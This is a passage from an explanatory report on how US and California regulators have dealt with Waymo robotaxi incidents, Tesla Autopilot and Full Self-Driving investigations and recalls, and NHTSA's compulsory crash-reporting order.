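Companies must now staff that line whenever their cars are on public roads. Somebody who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, and the same limit applies to the two-way voice link for emergency crews at the car. Officials can also electronically order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and KTVU reports that the company must clear them from an active emergency zone within two minutes of the order. Officials may move a stuck car.

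The 30-second limit is easy to check, and the 53-minute hold would clearly have violated it. The two-minute limit will be harder to meet, because a car that is in the way usually can't simply drive away.

The new immobilisation reports might also include few of the stops in a repeat of the blackout, because they leave out cars that start moving again by themselves. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and returned to the depot, so many of the 1,593 stops would probably not have qualified, however long they lasted.

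Three days after the new duties began, many Waymo cars sat idle in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The cars added to the congestion, though ABC7 did not report that they held up emergency crews that day.

The federal government also took up the problem that month, when Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called on developers to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. In a Bloomberg interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he said he wanted to make clear that "this is not acceptable". Morrison pointed out that crews arriving at an emergency do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of the way. NHTSA planned to meet the developers, but neither the request nor the meeting would legally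 bind them.

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area Democrat, proposed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a federal bill that would require standard protocols for first responders, a 24-hour hotline and a digital way for officials to block cars from an emergency zone. Mayor Lurie backed it on 28 July. In *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, DiFeliciantonio (2026) called this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city.

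Waymo supported the bill too. The company would have to change little, since officials said it already carried out many of the measures. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, told ABC7 that much of the bill was already in place in his city. The bill would matter more in states with weaker rules and for companies just starting out.

California has partly solved the problem of driverless cars at emergency scenes, just over four years after the first 911 calls in the city's count. The duties are specific and binding, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they work in a citywide emergency. By the end of July 2026, the federal response consisted of Morrison's request and Mullin's bill.

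### School buses

A software update caused the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as an obstruction and drive past the bus to get out of its way.

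In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on while a school bus still had its stop arm out. In one of the Austin incidents, a car started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

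Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and changed the software so that it no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. They installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

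Austin's school district disagreed and told NHTSA of five more incidents that November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it for part of the month. Later incidents are stronger evidence. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, and that its spokesperson said they had continued after the December recall.

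The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, described one of the later passes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

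Five human drivers passed the same bus, and the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop for it. This supports Waymo's view that people are bad at obeying this law. The recall could not settle the matter, because failures that look the same to a bystander can have different causes. The November update corrected a fault in how the software handled priority vehicles, whereas in January a person gave the wrong answer to a query from the software.

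By completing a software recall, a company shows that it found one cause of the behaviour, changed the code and installed the new version on every car. To show that the behaviour has stopped, it would need to count how often its cars meet a school bus and how often they pass one illegally. Neither figure is public, and NHTSA's summary withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

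In its recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents came after the update, but the faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the query opened nearly twelve months after it. Even if the monthly number of illegal passes had fallen by half, most of them would still have come after the update.

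Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, changes it made after the recall may have fixed the problem in the spring. However, a citation requires somebody to record the car and pursue the case, and school buses hardly run in the summer, so the autumn term is a better test.

Austin's school district had meanwhile asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school, and Atlanta's schools made a similar request. The districts could document each violation on video, but they could only ask the company to stop. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, followed up Austin's letter by asking Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

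This problem remains only partly solved because there is too little evidence that the cars now obey the law. But regulation did not come late, since the duty to stop existed before robotaxis and Waymo filed its recall less than three months after the first known incident.

### Road works

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reported more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo paused its freeway service and on 12 June notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. It had no software remedy yet and restricted freeway driving while it developed one, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle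 to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

By the autumn the cars were back on freeways, and the problem had returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

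On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. A spokesperson called the repeated incursions into closures an "imminent hazard" to public safety because workers and equipment were inside them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that restrictions and corrective actions had already followed similar incidents on 18 May.

The order came six days after the closure near Burlingame and did not affect Waymo's service on city streets. The DMV had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits in 2023. The agency's new power to restrict part of a service let it act faster against Waymo and with less disruption to passengers.

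Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It also paused freeway driving elsewhere, which the California order did not require. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

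The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if a car had a one-in-ten chance of hitting somebody each time it entered a closure, which would be an appalling risk, eleven incidents in a row would pass without a collision nearly a third of the time.

Waymo filed two more recalls later in November, as *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on the 21st. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no software fix for that problem on 30 November and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

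California's ban will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works. A new software version should not be enough, given what happened after the summer. Waymo could send cars with safety drivers past many real closures and report the result of each. If the cars handled 3,000 typical closures without entering any, the DMV could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. It would then have to decide whether that rate was safe enough for the people working inside the closures.

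The DMV imposed a binding ban about seven months after the first incidents in the recall. California took far longer to deal with tickets and emergency scenes. Because of the ban, Waymo's driverless cars no longer use the freeways at all, which keeps them away from the closures they failed to recognise. The problem will be only partly solved until the cars return to the freeways and stay out of closed lanes.

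## What have ten years of Tesla Autopilot investigations changed?

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system (Level 2), so the person at the wheel remains the driver while the car steers and controls its speed. For ten years, Tesla has defended Autopilot by saying that it needs constant supervision and that a driver who looks away is therefore responsible for what happens next. Federal investigators eventually asked whether Tesla had built a system that people would predictably stop supervising, a problem they call foreseeable misuse. Tesla did not recall Autopilot for this problem until December 2023.

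### The first death

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first known fatal crash involving Autopilot. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without seeking a recall, though it criticised how Tesla marketed the system, according to an Associated Press explainer in AgriNews (2023).

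The NTSB was tougher on Tesla that September. It found that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla's driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot. But it also found that Tesla's design had let him stop paying attention for long stretches, on a kind of road Tesla had not designed the system for. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they had designed them for, and to find better ways of telling whether a driver was paying attention. By February 2020 the other five had replied, but Tesla had not. The recommendations weren't binding, so Tesla faced no penalty for ignoring them.

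Tesla's cars checked for hands on the steering wheel, but some drivers found the check easy to fool, and even those who didn't try could pass it while looking at a phone. Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested ending the hands-on-wheel alerts for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed to this further weakening of the check and said an update was coming. NHTSA looked into the planned change, as Bishop (2023) reported in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*.

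Experience with automation may well make people worse at supervising it. The Associated Press pointed to studies in which people who start using automation come to trust it too much and stop concentrating. Driving 10,000 miles without a crash would strengthen that trust.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

After more Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021. It also questioned 12 other carmakers about their own systems.

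Tesla improved Autopilot's safety through a free over-the-air update, and NHTSA asked why the company had not filed a recall, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety*. When a company issues an ordinary update instead of a recall, it takes on none of a recall's duties, and NHTSA can't follow up with a recall query.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators studied event data recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras for 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. The other 510 crashes, which ran to August 2023, came from reports filed under the federal crash-reporting order. For these, investigators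 relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

The investigators set aside 489 of the 956 crashes. These included 165 in which another vehicle was at fault, 131 with too little evidence to classify, and 75 that involved the test version of Full Self-Driving. The remaining 467 fell into three types, which depend on how Autopilot works. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control manages speed and following distance, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

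| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path |
| Loss of traction | 145 | The car slid off a wet or slippery road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering cancelled Autosteer, but cruise control stayed on |

The frontal crashes were the deadliest, with 13 of them killing a total of 14 people. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

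For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 470 feet in five seconds, which is usually enough room to stop or steer away. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

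One of these crashes closely resembled the fatal crash in Williston. In July 2023 a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. Four months earlier, another Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention check. This is the most damaging finding for Tesla's defence, because blaming drivers who complied with a safeguard is much harder to justify than blaming drivers who defeated it.

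NHTSA also found that Autopilot's steering discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. If a driver tried to adjust the car's course, the wheel resisted, and then Autosteer switched off. The systems NHTSA tested from other carmakers let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on the driver with software that worked in so many places.

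The analysis does not show that Autopilot crashes more often than a person driving alone. The investigators studied crashes, not the occasions when drivers intervened in time. NHTSA acknowledged that the true crash rate is uncertain because of gaps in the data Tesla's cars send back. But NHTSA only needed to show an unreasonable risk to establish a defect, and hundreds of similar, avoidable crashes were strong evidence of such a risk.

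### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA began sharing its findings with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

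The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA described in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | What Tesla changed | Limits of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers cancel the steering without noticing | A new option starts Autopilot with one pull of the control, and steering by hand then cancels both functions | Off by default in cars already on the road |
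| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Drivers can still use it there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as it starts | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on | Tesla later altered how sensitive this was |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs | The number depends on whether a cabin camera is available |
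| Drivers miss the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The one-pull option addresses the accidental overrides. Without it, a driver who pushes the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer leaves cruise control running. If the driver doesn't notice, the car continues at speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined in detail 55 crashes that followed such overrides, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. With the option on, the same push also cancels cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

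Owners had to find this option in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while driving. The agency asked Tesla to justify both choices. Drivers who don't notice that they have cancelled the steering are unlikely to look for a setting that would alert them. Still, Tesla may have reasonably worried that changing a familiar control in two million cars overnight would confuse people.

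The recall also did less than the NTSB had asked for in 2017. It made Autopilot stricter on ordinary streets but did not limit it to the highways Tesla had designed it for.

### Did the recall work?

Tesla delivered the update quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars by its first quarterly report and 2,007,492, or 98.8% of those recalled, by January 2026. That share would be very hard to reach if owners had to visit a garage.

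However, this figure counts cars, and the defect was in how people behaved in them. A car counts as remedied even if its owner never turned on the one-pull option, its driver still looks at a phone for ten seconds at a time, or it later crashes in the way the recall was supposed to prevent.

By April 2024 NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. These were nine frontal crashes, six losses of traction and five accidental overrides. NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April, the same day it closed the main investigation. The *ODI Resume* (2024), a summary published by NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) when it opened the query, records no injuries in the 20 crashes.

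Those crashes show that the update didn't eliminate any of the three types, but it may have made them rarer. NHTSA had counted 216 such crashes in roughly a year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall, or about four a month, would be a large fall, but the comparison probably overstates the improvement because the 20 came from a preliminary count and many cars received the new software only partway through the period.

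The agency's tests were more discouraging. With the cabin camera obscured, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. This result covers only one condition, but it is important because a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera, and the car then falls back on something like the old check.

NHTSA also noticed that Tesla had released two updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and it wanted to know why Tesla had left the fixes out of it. NHTSA had made much the same complaint in 2021.

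NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, listed separately for cars with and without the update, which would let it compare their crash rates directly. The agency does not appear to have published the comparison or closed the query. If the query is still open, it has run for more than 31 months, longer than the 28 months from the start of the second investigation to the recall.

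The problem of keeping Autopilot drivers attentive is therefore partly solved. Tesla had a binding duty to fix the defect, and seven and a half years after the crash in Williston it changed the software in almost every car. But there is still no public evidence that its drivers watch the road more closely.

### Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can also change lanes and obey traffic signals on city streets, but a human must still supervise it. Because it does more of the driving, it can make more kinds of mistakes. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the test version because the software could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane.

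NHTSA opened its poor-visibility investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when glare or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. The agency suspected there were more, because Tesla's internal records made such crashes hard to identify.

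The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved warning system the next day. Tesla, which has an interest in the improvement looking effective, found that it might have affected three of the nine incidents, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the problem with glare. But when NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know which cars had the updated warning system or when they had received it.

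On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. According to the opening *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents and was concerned that the system failed to warn drivers properly even after the update. The preliminary stage took 17 months, about twice the agency's target. If the next stage meets its 18-month target, it will end in September 2027.

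A warning that comes too late also weakens Tesla's argument that the driver is responsible. Drivers can see glare through the windscreen but can't tell how badly it has affected the cameras, so they need a warning from the car, preferably several seconds before they have to act.

NHTSA's other investigation concerns traffic violations. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), published that October, lists 58 incidents in which cars on Full Self-Driving allegedly ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or made similar errors. Fourteen were crashes, and 23 people were hurt. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla ran a red light. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the software would repeat the mistake. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there.

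Some of the reports described cars going straight ahead from turn-only lanes, one of the faults in the 2023 recall. Tesla has changed its software a great deal since then, so the reports don't prove that the earlier fix failed. But Tesla's completion figures for that recall could not have shown that the fault had recurred, and its Autopilot figures can't show a recurrence either.

Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment on the investigation but released an update to Full Self-Driving that week. By 3 December NHTSA had received 62 complaints from drivers and others, up from 44, and it sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation, and for Tesla's opinion on whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

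The Autopilot investigation had mostly dealt with drivers who had time to act and didn't. Here NHTSA is asking whether even an attentive driver has enough time. If a car waits at a red light and then suddenly pulls out, the driver must notice, realise that the software is wrong and brake, perhaps within a second or two. A better camera in the cabin would not give the driver more time. If NHTSA finds that drivers often had no chance to react, it could no longer treat these crashes as failures of supervision, and Tesla would have to make the software obey the signals.

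### What NHTSA closed in Tesla's favour

Several other cases ended well for Tesla in 2026. In April, NHTSA closed its investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a car by phone over short distances, usually in a car park. The feature was on nearly 2.6 million cars and had led to about 100 reported crashes, mostly with parked cars, gates and garage doors (Goytia, *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*, 2026). None had injured anyone. Tesla had released updates to detect obstacles and blocked cameras better (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026), and NHTSA did not ask for a recall.

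On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed a case it had opened in 2022 about 695,000 Tesla vehicles that could brake for no apparent reason. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had sent out a software fix in early 2022. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) reports the agency's count of complaints as 300 when the case opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure.

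People tend to report a fault more often while it is in the news, which probably explains part of that fall. But the fall is still better evidence of a working fix than anything NHTSA has published on the Autopilot recall, because it is based on counts of the problem itself. These closures also suggest that the agency's response to silent updates depends on how serious the harm is, since it objected to them in 2021, when people were dying in the crashes, but accepted them in 2026 for property damage such as dented garage doors.

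A fatal crash in Texas shows why investigators need to examine the driver's actions carefully. A Model 3 ran into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 called the system Autopilot, but Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identified it as Full Self-Driving and reported that NHTSA was also investigating. The finding supports Tesla's account of that crash, but it has little bearing on the frontal crashes, in which most drivers did almost nothing.

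By early December NHTSA had also rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration. It found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed, according to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026).

### The names

NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the car too much, because it suggests that nobody needs to be in control. Other carmakers generally chose names with words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA did not make Tesla change the name, but California ordered the company to do so.

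California's DMV licenses carmakers and dealers as well as robotaxis, and state law forbids them to advertise misleadingly. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and claimed that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not do. The DMV filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences in November 2023, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla later renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

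An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, found both names misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. The dealer suspension would begin after 60 days unless Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" or confirmed that its cars could drive without a human's active monitoring.

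Tesla dismissed the ruling as a consumer-protection order about a name, and said that no customer had complained. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reported that a spokesperson would not explain how the company knew this. The defence is odd because California buyers had already sued Tesla over its self-driving claims, and people misled by a name about what a car can do may not realise it until something goes wrong.

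Tesla nevertheless complied, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend the licence. Accounts differ on what Tesla changed. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported that Tesla had renamed Autopilot "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reported that Tesla had discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada. Autopilot had always combined cruise control with Autosteer, so both could be right if Tesla kept the cruise control but stopped offering Autosteer with it.

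Four days before the DMV's announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Carscoops found the timing strange, but Tesla had only until 14 February to seek a court review and would have lost that right by waiting for the DMV's answer. Tesla filed in California's Superior Court, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

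The buyers have had less success. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them bring class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because the buyers had not proved that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. This reason is unrelated to whether the statement was true, but the ruling makes such claims much less attractive to pursue because each buyer's loss is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

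California has solved the narrow problem of the name "Autopilot", unless Tesla wins its case. The DMV made a binding order and threatened Tesla's dealer licence, and Tesla stopped using the name within two months. NHTSA had criticised the name for nine years without getting Tesla to drop it. But the order covered only marketing and didn't require Tesla to change the cars it had already sold, and "Full Self-Driving" remains on sale with a qualifier in brackets.

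### Is human supervision now standard?

Other carmakers also sell software that steers and controls speed under human supervision. NHTSA's comparison suggests that many of them encouraged supervision better than Tesla did before the recall, so a fair test of human-supervised driving software would have to use a stricter system than Autopilot.

Ford's BlueCruise, one such system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on highways that Ford has approved, and a camera checks whether their eyes are on the road. It thus has both of the safeguards that the NTSB recommended in 2017. Still, in early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. NHTSA opened an investigation that April and upgraded it in January 2025.

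The two BlueCruise crashes show that the frontal crash with a stopped vehicle, which prompted NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in 2021, can also happen in a car with much stricter limits, though two crashes are too few to establish whether BlueCruise is more or less safe than Autopilot. A camera can confirm that a driver is facing forward, but not that the driver has understood what is ahead and is ready to brake. Staying attentive and ready gets harder the longer the software drives without a mistake.

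Companies now routinely sell capable software on the condition that a human supervises it. No federal standard requires a Level 2 car to check that its driver is watching the road, and NHTSA can act against a weak check only by showing that it is a defect. Regulators also now assume that supervision is an acceptable way to divide the work between driver and software. When NHTSA opened the traffic-violation case in 2025, it wrote that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", and California's 2026 permit rules exclude supervised systems.

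Tesla itself is starting to give up the arrangement that makes the driver responsible for watching the road. In October 2026 NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026). NHTSA describes those cars as running an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task, so if the allegation is true, Tesla can't answer that the driver should have been watching.

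## What have compulsory crash reports revealed, and what do they leave out?

More than half of the 956 crashes in NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation came from reports that companies must file under the agency's Standing General Order. The order covers certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA issued it in June 2021, five years after the first known death on Autopilot. Until then, the agency had no reliable way to learn whether software had been steering when a car crashed.

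### Why the older rules missed these crashes

Carmakers already sent NHTSA "early warning" reports about deaths and injuries. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why these reports were little help with automation. A carmaker had to report a death only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports were quarterly and did not identify which cars had Level 2 or automated driving systems. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that operated automated cars but did not make them usually had to report nothing.

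A bereaved family with no reason to suspect the software would not allege a defect in it, so the death might never appear in the reports. If it did, NHTSA could learn of it too late to send investigators while the evidence was fresh.

NHTSA could fix this under existing law, which allowed it to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports" and treated driving software as vehicle equipment. It served the first order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

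The order applies only to the 106 companies it now names. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million for two incomplete reports under the order.

### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current test. A company must file a report if all four of these conditions hold:

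1. The crash happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States. A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It counts even if the company's car touched nothing but contributed to another vehicle's collision.
2. The system was in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.
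3. The company has heard of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. It does not have to have verified what it heard.
4. The crash caused one of the harms in the table that require a report.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
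| An air bag deployed in any vehicle | Five days | Five days |
| Any vehicle needed towing | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

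The five days are calendar days, counted from when the company learns of the crash. If the company later receives important new information on certain points, such as the severity of an injury, it must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month.

The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that its software handed control back just before impact. NHTSA also wants to capture crashes in which drivers were confused about whether they or the car were in control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the industry, asked for a five-second window to match European rules.

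NHTSA's Autopilot investigation is a good argument against the Alliance's shorter reporting window. The agency studied in detail 55 crashes that happened after drivers had accidentally cancelled Autosteer, and 12 of them occurred five seconds or more after the override. Tesla might not have had to report those 12 under the Alliance's proposal, even though confusion about who was steering was what made them dangerous.

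But a report is not evidence that the software was at fault. Because the window is long, the driver may have taken over 20 seconds before the crash. Another car may also have run a red light.

### What NHTSA dropped in 2025

The agency amended the order in August 2021 without changing its substance. Its 2023 and 2025 amendments changed what companies had to report and how quickly.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
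| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user | One day, then an update on day ten | One day, then an update on day ten | Five days |
| Air bag or tow-away, with no such harm | One day | Five days | Five days, but no tow-aways for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, without some minor damage |
| A month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |

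NHTSA said it dropped the one-day reports because companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It also said that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly serious crash. Some commenters said a one-day deadline made mistakes more likely.

These reasons are good, but informal calls depend on a company's willingness to be candid, and Cruise's first contacts with regulators in 2023 show how much a call can leave out. A written report gives the agency something it can enforce, and five days is still soon enough for one, provided the company reports truthfully.

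NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. It no longer requires reports of some minor collisions, because its experience with thousands of reports suggested that "fender benders" rarely helped its investigators. This exemption may turn out to be small because, as the Alliance points out, even minor damage to a car with many sensors can cost more than $1,000 to repair.

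NHTSA's decision to stop requiring tow-away reports for Level 2 cars is harder to defend. A car can hit a barrier hard enough to need towing without setting off an air bag or sending anyone to hospital. NHTSA kept the requirement for automated driving systems because they have more control over the car. But such a crash can reveal a steering fault in a Level 2 car just as well, and there are far more Level 2 cars.

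The agency estimates that the changes cut the industry's paperwork by 39%, from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. Its supporting statement also gives the reduction as 30,220.5 hours, which is inconsistent with those totals. The remaining work would cost the companies about $2.4 million a year in labour, or roughly $22,000 each.

The Alliance considers NHTSA's estimate far too low. Carmakers must check every crash they hear about to see whether it must be reported, and they received about 18,000 relevant claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. By model year 2025, roughly half of new vehicles were available with Level 2 steering assistance, so the work will grow. The Alliance is probably right that the estimate is too low, but even ten times that amount would come to only about $1.50 for each new vehicle sold in the United States.

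### Is the order still in force?

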